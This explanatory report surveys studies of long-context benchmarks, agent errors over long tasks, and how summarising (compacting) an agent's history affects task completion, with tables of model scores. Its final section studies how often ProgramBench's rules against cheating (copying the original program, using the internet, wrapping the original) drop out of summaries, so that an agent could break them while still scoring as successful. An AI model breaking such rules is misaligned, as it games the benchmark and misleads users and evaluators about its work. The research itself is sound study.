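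Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) found that developers had used different versions of MRCR and needle tests, including a Google version that outsiders could not obtain.

The test may be close to solved at half the length. AnotherWrapper's leaderboard *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)*, updated in September 2026, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 98.5%.

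GraphWalks, another test, gives the model a long list of links between nodes in a network. The model has to either follow links outward from a starting node or find every node that links to a given one. Agentpedia reports results from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5, on a scale where 100 means the model listed all the right nodes and no wrong ones. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 79.4 on following links and 97.5 on finding incoming ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1 and 83.3. A model's performance at a given length can therefore differ widely between tasks.

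When Anthropic shortened the GraphWalks link-following task to 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5's score rose from 79.4 to 91.1. However, Chroma notes that longer GraphWalks inputs also contain larger networks, so the gain cannot be attributed to length alone.

All these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The newer models probably do better, but this is not certain, since Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6.

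### Agents in growing environments

An agent has to decide what to look at, unlike a model in a reading test, which receives all the text at once. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests agents in this situation on 15 office tasks, varying the amount of data in the environment while keeping the instructions the same. In one task, the agent has to collect exam dates from a course website and from emails, and enter them in a spreadsheet. The researchers can increase the amount of data by adding courses, announcements and irrelevant emails.

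They measured the size of an environment by the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see everything relevant, from 8,000 to 256,000. Each model made 75 attempts at each size, and a script checked whether the final files and databases were correct. *LOCA-bench* appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The table shows the share of tasks completed, by size of environment in tokens:

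| Model | Context window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200,000 | 69.3% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
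| GLM-4.7 | 200,000 | 76.0% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Every model got much worse, and the decline began well before its window was full. Some of the later losses occurred because the harness cut off the oldest part of any history that exceeded the window, so the agent had to look things up again. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 used an average of 433,000 tokens per run, more than twice its window. But GPT-5.2 used an average of only 141,000 tokens of its 400,000-token window and still failed most of the tasks.

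The researchers found several kinds of mistake that were rare in small environments. One agent had to list all products that met certain criteria in a shop with more than 200 products. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. Agents also ignored instructions about column names. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most models stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read. Gemini 3 Flash averaged only 101,000 tokens in 128,000-token environments, so it probably often missed part of the data.

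The falling scores combine the effects of context rot and of the extra work that a larger environment can bring. If an agent handled each exam correctly 99% of the time, regardless of its context, it would complete a perfect schedule of 10 exams 90% of the time but one of 320 exams only 4% of the time. *LOCA-bench* counts any mistake as a failure, so it cannot separate the two effects. Its results still describe a real difficulty for agents, since larger jobs usually involve both more text and more items.

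### Managing the agent's context

Zeng and colleagues also tested ways of managing the context in environments of 128,000 tokens:

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Deleting old reasoning | 37.3% | 28.0% | 12.0% |
| Compaction | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Telling the model how much space is left | 41.3% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
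| Letting the model keep notes in files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Letting the model call tools from a program | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

With 75 attempts per score, chance can easily produce differences of several points, so most of these comparisons are inconclusive. The result for programs is more convincing because all the models improved. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the method.

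With this method, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, and only the program's final result goes into the history. To find products that are running low, for example, the program can go through every page of the catalogue and return a list of ten names. The method shortened GPT-5.2's average run from 141,000 to 102,000 tokens. Shorter histories may not be the only reason for the improvement. A program also repeats a step reliably, which a model may fail to do even in a short context, and the agents in the experiment seemed to stop going through pages too early.

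A more elaborate agent framework did not always help. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 26.7% in Anthropic's framework, partly because it started sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed.

### Questions about an agent's log

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer histories, from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. Each history is the log of a game in which a simple program tries to guess a hidden Pokémon. After each wrong guess, the game reports which attributes were right and whether numbers were too high or too low, and a search tool lists the remaining candidates. The model then answers questions about the log, such as how often an attribute came up or which Pokémon fits all the clues.

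Grok 4.1 scored above 50 out of 100 even at 2 million tokens. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined markedly beyond 256,000 tokens. At a million tokens, GPT-4.1 scored below 30 and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40, while open-weight models scored close to zero. When the researchers replaced all names with codes such as "Item_84", nearly every model failed to identify the hidden item, which suggests that the models had partly relied on prior knowledge of Pokémon.

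The amount of text that a model has to examine for an answer seems to matter more than the total. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on logs that were all 128,000 tokens long:

| Type of question and log | Tokens needed for the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Game feedback, few long turns | 536 | 68.2% |
| Game feedback, many short turns | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Search results, many short turns | 3,041 | 36.0% |
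| Search results, few long turns | 11,440 | 25.3% |

These are only four averages from one model, and the questions about search results may be harder for other reasons. But the pattern is consistent with combining many facts being harder than finding one.

The researchers also gave a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, four systems for storing and searching the log. None of the systems did better at most log lengths than the same model did by reading the log directly. The systems used standard settings and retrieved five passages per question, which is a poor fit for a puzzle in which every clue can matter.

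In *AgentLongBench*, a program wrote the logs and models then answered questions about them. The benchmark therefore measures how well models read an agent's history, but it does not show what happens when a model has to continue from its own mistakes.

### How earlier errors lead to later ones

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list that assigns numbers to many common words. Each turn, it gets one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

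If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Raising that accuracy to 99.9% extends the length to 693 steps. Improvements that look tiny on a short test can therefore make much longer jobs possible.

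In the experiment, however, accuracy per step declined as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose how many of them were wrong. Even with an entirely correct history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. They also did worse the more errors the history contained, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This probably happens because models learn to continue text with what is most likely to follow, and another mistake is more likely after a history full of mistakes.

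The two effects responded differently to model size. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them worse. Reasoning helped more than size. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. In a separate test of adding many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy.

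Similar failures occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are judgements of resemblance and do not establish what caused the failures.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, examined which parts of a simple task break down. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, processed and numbered 400 records one at a time. It made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one number in the history by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Reminding it of the correct number before each message fixed the numbering within two steps. Adding irrelevant text before each record also disrupted the numbering in all 20 runs, although the input stayed well within the context window. The experiment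 tested only one small model, but it shows how an agent can keep carrying a wrong value forward if nothing prompts it to check.

### When the error is also in the world

Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that removing mistakes from an agent's history could help. They found that keeping only the most recent turns helped models without reasoning. But an agent's mistakes can also change files and databases, and deleting the mistakes from the history does not undo those changes.

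Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens in this case with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They stopped agents at 319 points where they had just saved a wrong value. The two models then continued from there with different versions of the history, and the researchers measured how many of the next few values ended up correct:

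- With a note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% after a note of the same length without useful content.
- With a history edited to look as if the agent had saved the correct value, they got 44% right, compared with 50% for the unedited history.

The false history did harm even though it contained the correct value, possibly because the models took the step as finished and did not go back to it. Most runs also used up their limit of 24 steps, so some models might have fixed the error with a higher limit.

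A second experiment used simulated everyday apps. When a change had not gone through, agents completed 45% of tasks after an error message but only 28% after a false success message. When the change had gone through, they completed 38% after an error message and 49% after a success message. For an agent that summarises its history, a summary that wrongly lists a step as done may be worse than one that describes the mistake.

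Saving progress in files protects it from compaction, but errors in those files can also outlast any change to the context. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that build a table with a missing filter or a wrong identifier and then rely on it in every later step.

Agents often have the information they need to notice such mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the history contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample overstates how often agents ignore such evidence, because it excludes runs in which they used it and recovered.

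Whether an agent recovers from an early mistake also depends on how it chooses its actions. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that decided one step at a time rarely recovered, while agents that compared possible sequences of steps before acting often did.

### From test scores to limits on work

A test can establish a model's effective context only for a given task and standard of success. On *LOCA-bench*, GPT-5.2's effective context is 64,000 tokens if it has to succeed at least half the time, but 16,000 if it has to succeed 70% of the time. The share of the advertised window that models can reliably use varies too much for any general rule, including the 50% to 65% that CodingFleet cites. GPT-5.2's 64,000 tokens are 16% of its window, while Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on one GraphWalks task with its window full.

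A model that scores poorly on inputs of a million tokens may still be able to do a job that involves a million tokens, because an agent may never need all of them in its context at once. It can search a file, run a program over a database, or work through one part at a time. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks", which is more than fits in its window at once. Anthropic gives no score to support this claim about its own product, but the long-input tests don't contradict it.

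Agents can also check their work, whereas the first answer in a reading test is final. For example, a coding agent that misremembers a function's name gets an error message and can look the name up. By the formula above, an agent with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If it noticed and corrected nine out of ten errors, it would have an even chance of completing 693.

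High scores can overstate how well a model will do on long jobs. A model that finds a needle 99% of the time may still fail a job that requires hundreds of such lookups, especially if its mistakes go unnoticed.

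## Experiments on finishing a task after the history is summarised

An agent on a long task eventually has to continue from a summary of its earlier work. To measure the effect, researchers replace an agent's history with a summary partway through a task and count how often the agent still finishes. In one experiment, agents failed more than 40% of the time on tasks they had previously solved. In another, two models scored about the same regardless of how often they compacted their history. Differences in how the experiments were designed explain much of the gap between these results.

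### How compaction works

Harnesses differ in the details, but compaction usually has four steps:

1. **Trigger.** After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90% to 95% of the window.
2. **Summary.** The harness prompts the model to summarise the work so far. In OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents, the prompt asks for what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. It also asks for important technical decisions and for user requests and constraints that should persist.
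3. **Text kept word for word.** The harness discards the old history except for selected parts. OpenCode keeps its own standing instructions, so the user's request survives only if the summary restates it. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, also keep the last two turns. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, keep the task instruction and the last turn.
4. **Restart.** The model continues from the summary and the kept text. Files on disk stay as they were. When the context fills up again, the model summarises the earlier summary together with the newer work.

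A summary usually includes a plan as well as a record of events, and the plan can be wrong even if the record is right. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 included requests for decisions or next steps.

Models write short summaries when they are left to choose the length. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026), four open-weight models summarised histories of different lengths. The average summary grew from 981 tokens for a history of about 2,000 tokens to 3,015 tokens for a history of 98,000, or about 3% of the original. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one made little difference.

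Summaries of the same history also varied from run to run. With 96,000 tokens of history, the standard deviation of summary length ranged from 43% to 172% of the average, depending on the model. The models tested had at most 120 billion parameters, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

### Clearing tool results and saving the history

Agents often use two other methods alongside summaries. The simpler one clears old tool results, such as test output or the text of a web page. OpenCode's version keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent output and replaces older output with a short placeholder, but leaves the record of which commands the agent ran. This method doesn't call the model or reword anything, so it cannot distort what remains. The agent can often recover a cleared result by running the command again.

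According to Salle and colleagues, Anthropic reports that clearing tool results improved its score on an internal search test by 29%. The gains of one to three points on *LOCA-bench* described earlier were too small to be conclusive.

The other method saves the full history to a file before compaction and includes the file's location in the summary. As with other external memory, this helps only if the agent checks the file, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

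### CompAct-Bench

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, tested how well twelve models summarise for an agent that then has to finish the job. They used 79 difficult web-search questions, 96 repairs to real software and 25 workspace tasks involving files and tools. The experiment had four stages:

1. An agent attempted each task three times with its full history. The researchers kept only tasks that it solved all three times and that took at least eight rounds. They chose one successful run of each task as a reference.
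2. They cut each reference run at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length, using one cut point per task.
3. Each of the twelve models summarised the history before the cut in about 10% of its original length. The standing instructions and the user's task stayed word for word and did not count towards the 10%.
4. The original agent, called the executor, continued from the summary and from the files as they stood at the cut. It made three attempts with each summary and could take only as many actions as the reference run had left.

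Claude Opus 4.8 was the executor for search and coding, and GPT-5.5 Codex for workspace tasks. The executor, the files and the action limit were the same for all the summarisers, so the experiment gives a fair comparison between them. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded for some of the models:

| Model writing the summary | Search | Coding | Workspace | All tasks | 95% interval |
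|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0% | 81.2% | 40.0% | 68.5% | 62.0–74.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 75.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% | 59.0–72.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6% | 79.2% | 32.0% | 62.0% | 55.5–68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9% | 76.0% | 20.0% | 59.5% | 53.0–66.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 32.9% | 75.0% | 24.0% | 52.0% | 45.5–58.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6% | 67.7% | 8.0% | 46.0% | 40.0–52.5% |
| Average of all twelve | 43.2% | 74.2% | 32.0% | 56.7% | |

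The best and worst models clearly differ, but the order of the top few could be due to chance. The workspace scores are especially uncertain because they come from only 25 tasks. Claude Opus 5's interval there runs from 20% to 60%.

Summarising probably does not account for the whole fall from 100% to 56.7%, because some tasks will have passed the initial screening by luck. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time still has a 51% chance of solving it three times in a row.

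The action limit may matter more. It came from a single successful run, which may have been unusually quick, and between 92% and 98% of failed attempts ran out of actions, depending on task type. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the executor would have finished within the same limit with its full history. Their experiment is therefore better for ranking summarisers than for measuring how much summarising reduces task completion overall.

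### Progress in the context and on disk

Averaged over the twelve summarisers, moving the cut from 25% to 75% lowered the success rate in search from 52.9% to 34.6% and raised it in coding from 64.0% to 86.1%. The history was longer at the later cut in both cases, so its length cannot explain the opposite trends.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the agent's progress was. A search agent's progress consists of candidates, rejected answers and open leads, which exist only in its context. A coding agent has also changed files, and those changes are still on disk after the cut. To test this explanation, the researchers had the executor continue with no summary at all. For coding, they also tried undoing all the earlier changes to the program:

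| What the executor had | 25% cut | 50% cut | 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search: summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Coding: no summary, earlier changes undone | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding: no summary, earlier changes kept | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding: summary, earlier changes kept | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

At the last cut, the changes on disk raised coding success by 56 points, and the summary added another 14. Coding agents therefore recovered most of their progress from the files. The summary may have helped because the files did not show which fixes the agents had rejected or what they planned to do next.

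The timing of the first file edit supports the same conclusion. The agent had edited the program in 30% of coding tasks by the 25% cut and in 88% by the 75% cut. Success averaged 86.9% on tasks where it had made an edit before the cut and 53.0% where it had not. Whether it had already run tests made almost no difference.

The drop in search scores at later cuts was more likely caused by the agent having fewer actions left to repeat lost searches than by worse summaries. The summary added 26 to 27 points at every cut, and scores fell by about as much without a summary as with one. Coding agents had less need of extra actions. At the 75% cut, 41% of their successful attempts finished within two actions.

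### Omission and distortion

To measure how often summaries omit or distort information, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list what an agent would need to know at each point where the history was cut. The lists came to about 28 items per task. The model then compared them with the summaries, which preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%.

Agents often repeated work because the summary had left something out. In failed attempts, they redid finished work 18 percentage points more often when the summary lacked an important fact, and many then ran out of actions.

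Distortions in the summary can make an agent stop too soon. A common one was presenting a guess as a settled conclusion, which occurred in 56.7% of the failed attempts that ended early and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. Because the analysis covers only failures, it cannot show how much either kind of error raises the risk of failing.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar errors in smaller open-weight models. In one search task, an agent had three candidates, and the summary dropped the one who turned out to be the right answer. The agent never returned to him. In a coding task, the agent was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. Omissions accounted for about 90% of the failures in this study.

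Summarising can also help. In one *CompAct-Bench* search task, the agent had spent 145 rounds testing dozens of candidates. The article it needed had appeared in its search results in round 22, but it had never opened the link. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary mentioned the article, and the executor confirmed the answer in three actions. The reference run, which kept its full history, needed 49 more actions to find it. Most of the other summaries did not mention the article but still led to the answer faster than the reference run.

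### Long jobs with many compactions

Salle and colleagues studied much longer jobs, in which an agent may compact its history many times. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenCode on three benchmarks:

- PaperBench, in which the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. They used three papers.
- ProgramBench, in which it rebuilds a program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. They used two programs.
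- PostTrainBench, in which it trains a small language model to do better on a given test. They used two models and three tests.

They then varied the threshold that triggers compaction between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted its history about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, all three averaged two or fewer compactions per run.

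The token threshold at which the history was summarised made no measurable difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 out of 1 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly level across thresholds. Gemini summarised its history too rarely to show an effect.

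GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline after about eight. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or may have had more practice at continuing from them. If so, compaction should do less harm as models improve. But GPT-5.3-Codex's runs with the most compactions also spent much of their time repeating the same checks, so some of those runs may have compacted often because they were already going badly.

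The researchers also compared five methods at the lowest threshold, and none clearly beat an ordinary summary written by the agent's own model. Some did worse on PaperBench:

- Removing the agent's earlier reasoning before summarising lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43. It did not lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex.
- Having the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries also lowered GPT-5.4 to 0.43, and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex from 0.38 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 was largely unaffected.
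- Saving the full history to a file made little difference to the two newer models. GPT-5.3-Codex fell to about 0.24.

Clearing old tool results scored close to an ordinary summary for every model on PaperBench.

These comparisons rest on very few runs. Each task ran twice per setting, so a PaperBench score is the average of six runs and a ProgramBench score is the average of four. If scores on a task typically varied by 0.1 from run to run, comparing two sets of six runs could miss a real difference of about 0.1. On PostTrainBench, the 95% intervals overlapped at every threshold for every model.

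The scores also exclude runs that produced no valid result, so they would not reflect any harm from compaction that made a run fail completely. Such failures were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, but no compaction method had consistently more of them.

### Why the results differ

The two studies tested compaction under very different conditions:

| | CompAct-Bench | Salle and colleagues |
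|---|---|---|
| Length of history | 2,300 to 90,000 tokens on average, by task type and cut | 160,000 to 380,000 tokens |
| Length of summary | About 10% of the history | No fixed length |
| Compactions per run | 1 | 0.7 to 28 on average, excluding Gemini |
| Limit on further work | Actions left in the reference run | 6 to 10 hours for the whole job |
| Where progress was | In the context for search, partly in files for the rest | Mostly in files |

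The 10% limit was severe for short histories but generous for long ones. A coding history of 2,300 tokens had to shrink to about 230, whereas Cim and colleagues' models would have used nearly 1,000. A workspace history of 90,000 tokens could have a summary of about 9,000, three times what those models wrote for a slightly longer text. Yet coding agents did best and workspace agents worst, so the severity of the cut cannot be the main explanation for the difference in their results.

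The limit on further work probably matters more. An agent that loses a fact can often find it again, but this takes time. Successful coding attempts in CompAct-Bench used a median of 86% of the allowed actions, which left little room for repeating work. By contrast, Salle and colleagues' agents had hours to reread their files.

Files also made a large difference within CompAct-Bench itself. In Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, nearly all the important progress was on disk, which is why they call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". The agent also receives its goal once, at the start, and no user changes it later. A high score under these conditions is weak evidence that an agent still follows its instructions, because summaries can lose rules without lowering the score.

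Compaction does not work for every task. Salle and colleagues cite a GPT-5 agent with compaction that scored 70.5 on a web-search benchmark but 0.1 on a test whose answers depend on almost every line of the input.

Neither study compares agents that have their full history with agents that have a summary and otherwise work under the same conditions. Three other studies come closer, because their tasks fit in a larger window. The table shows the share of tasks that the same model solved with and without compaction, before any training for it:

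| Model and benchmark | Full history | With compaction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 84.1% | 76.8% | Min and Chen |
| MiniMax-M3, AppWorld | 85.3% | 74.8% | Min and Chen |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OfficeBench | 82.1% | 78.9% | Min and Chen |
| MiniMax-M3, OfficeBench | 82.1% | 84.2% | Min and Chen |
| Qwen3.5-4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 49.2% | 40.7% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SWE-bench Verified | 49.8% | 45.8% | Jiang and colleagues |
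| GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | 59.5% | 59.8% | Li and colleagues |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20.6% | 21.3% | Li and colleagues |

AppWorld and OfficeBench contain tasks in simulated apps and office programs. BrowseComp-Plus contains web-search questions, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench contain software and command-line tasks.

Compaction lowered scores by 3 to 11 points in five of the eight comparisons and made little difference in the other three. GLM-4.5-Air could use more tokens in total with compaction than without it, which may have hidden a loss. Even so, the losses were much smaller than the 43-point loss in CompAct-Bench. This suggests that the action limit and the choice of tasks contributed a good deal to that result, although the models and summary lengths also differed.

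### Training models to work with summaries

The same agent can solve more tasks when it is given better summaries. Li and colleagues had three models write summaries for one coding agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, which solved 49.0% of tasks with the weakest summariser and 55.5% with the best.

Li and colleagues' method, CompactionRL, jointly trains a model to do tasks and to write summaries. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. The only reward is for completing the task. The researchers do not score the summaries separately, because it is hard to know in advance which details will be useful.

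Compaction splits a run into segments, which causes two problems for training. If every segment had equal weight, a run with more compactions would count for more, so CompactionRL gives equal weight to every token instead. Training on each segment separately would also make the final reward look closer to early choices than it was. The method therefore reduces the credit for earlier segments:

credit = credit within the segment × (γλ)^N

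Here N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments, and γλ is slightly below 1. GLM-4.5-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4% to 60.0% without the equal weighting, and to 63.0% without the reduced credit.

All the models in the next table used compaction during testing, with at most three compactions per task:

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
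|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| On tasks without compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| On tasks with compaction, but not on writing summaries | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

CompactionRL raised scores by 4.9 to 6.7 points over the models without further training. Training the models to write summaries accounted for about 2 of those points on SWE-bench. It seemed to matter more on Terminal-Bench, where models trained with compaction but not trained to summarise scored no higher than before.

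Training with a longer window was not clearly better than CompactionRL. Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air without compaction in a 160,000-token window, twice the usual size. With its full history, that model solved 64.0% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 66.4% for the model trained with CompactionRL.

Summaries that work better for one agent may not work better for another. Developers used CompactionRL in training GLM-5.2, but that model came ninth out of twelve in CompAct-Bench. CompactionRL trains a model to continue from its own summaries, whereas in CompAct-Bench models from Anthropic and OpenAI had to continue from GLM-5.2's. GLM-4.5-Air's summaries also grew longer during training, and the 10% limit would remove the advantage of that extra length.

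A reward for completing the task gives little guidance about any one summary, since success depends on many later steps. Jiang and colleagues add a more direct signal in their method, RECAP. A good summary, in their view, should leave the agent behaving as it would with its full history. Training therefore aims to maximise:

task success − λ × D

D measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when it is given the summary instead of the full history. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, summed over the tokens the agent writes after compaction. It is zero if the agent's behaviour does not change. λ sets the weight given to D.

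The added term rewards summaries that change the agent's behaviour less. It also trains the agent, when it has only a summary, to act more as it would with the full history. The researchers tested RECAP on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with a window of 32,000 tokens:

| Training | Compaction | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Task reward only | Yes | 58.2% | 46.8% |
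| RECAP | Yes | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Task reward only, window of 128,000 | No | 63.8% | 55.5% |

RECAP beat training on the task reward alone by 4.6 and 4.3 points. On web search, it scored nearly as high as a model with four times the context window. Rewarding better summaries alone lowered the web-search score by 1.5 points and raised the coding score by 1.1. The larger gains came from also training the agent's actions after compaction.

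RECAP treats the agent's behaviour with the full history as the ideal. This may hold the agent back when the history contains errors or distractions that a summary would remove. CompactionRL allowed at most three compactions per task, and RECAP's most demanding test, with a 16,000-token window, allowed up to seven, so neither experiment tested dozens of compactions.

### Checking summaries before the agent uses them

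Other methods look for errors in a summary without retraining the model. Min and Chen examined 667 summaries from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, and checked whether each entry had a source in a tool result or an earlier summary. They found no source for 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, compared with 67.7% of open to-do items. The model had written these unsourced to-do items itself, and after compaction the agent could not distinguish them from facts.

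In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific summary entry. Tool results did not support 22 of those entries and contradicted another three. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, so the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for.

Min and Chen's remedy is to delete entries that have no source. A separate model gives the probability that each entry came from a tool result or the previous summary, and the software removes any entry below 50%. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved three times out of three:

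| Model and benchmark | Ordinary summary | After deleting entries | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 64.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M3, AppWorld | 55.4% | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OfficeBench | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| MiniMax-M3, OfficeBench | 74.7% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

Average success rose less in three of the four settings, by 1.1 to 5.3 points, and fell by 1.0 point in the fourth. The method made agents more consistent, but it does not identify false statements. Entries without a source were correct 90.6% of the time, almost as often as those with one (92.2%).

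*Slipstream* instead checks a summary against what the agent does next. The agent keeps working with its full history while a model writes the summary in parallel. A judge checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans that the agent relied on in the few steps it took during that time, and the system repairs the summary if it doesn't. This raised success by 1.3 to 8.8 points over ordinary compaction in two small open-weight models. Writing the summary in parallel without the check saved time but did not improve accuracy.

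The check can catch only errors that soon affect the agent's behaviour. In the coding tasks, 88% of errors first did so within three steps, but an error in a rule about the final step of a long job might not matter for hours. Deleting entries without a source was fairly safe in Min and Chen's experiments because the user gave a single instruction, which stayed in the context word for word. They did not test it in longer conversations, where a user may add instructions that remain only in the summary.

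## Evidence on which instructions survive summarisation

An agent's finished work is usually on disk, but a rule, such as the earlier example of leaving the payment module alone, may exist only in the context. If a summary drops the rule and the agent then breaks it, the agent has failed its user, but a benchmark that scores only the finished work still counts the run as a success.

### Three rules against cheating

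Salle and colleagues found that compaction had little effect on the newer models' task scores. They also checked whether the summaries still contained the task's rules on ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild an existing program. The rules forbid copying the original program's source code or binary, using the internet, and writing a wrapper around the original instead of a new implementation. They appear only in the first message, which the harness discards at compaction, though the compaction prompt asks the model to keep the user's constraints.

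Claude Sonnet 5 read each summary and marked which rules it still contained. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary in a run, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the 30th. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Rules missing from the average summary | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
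| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

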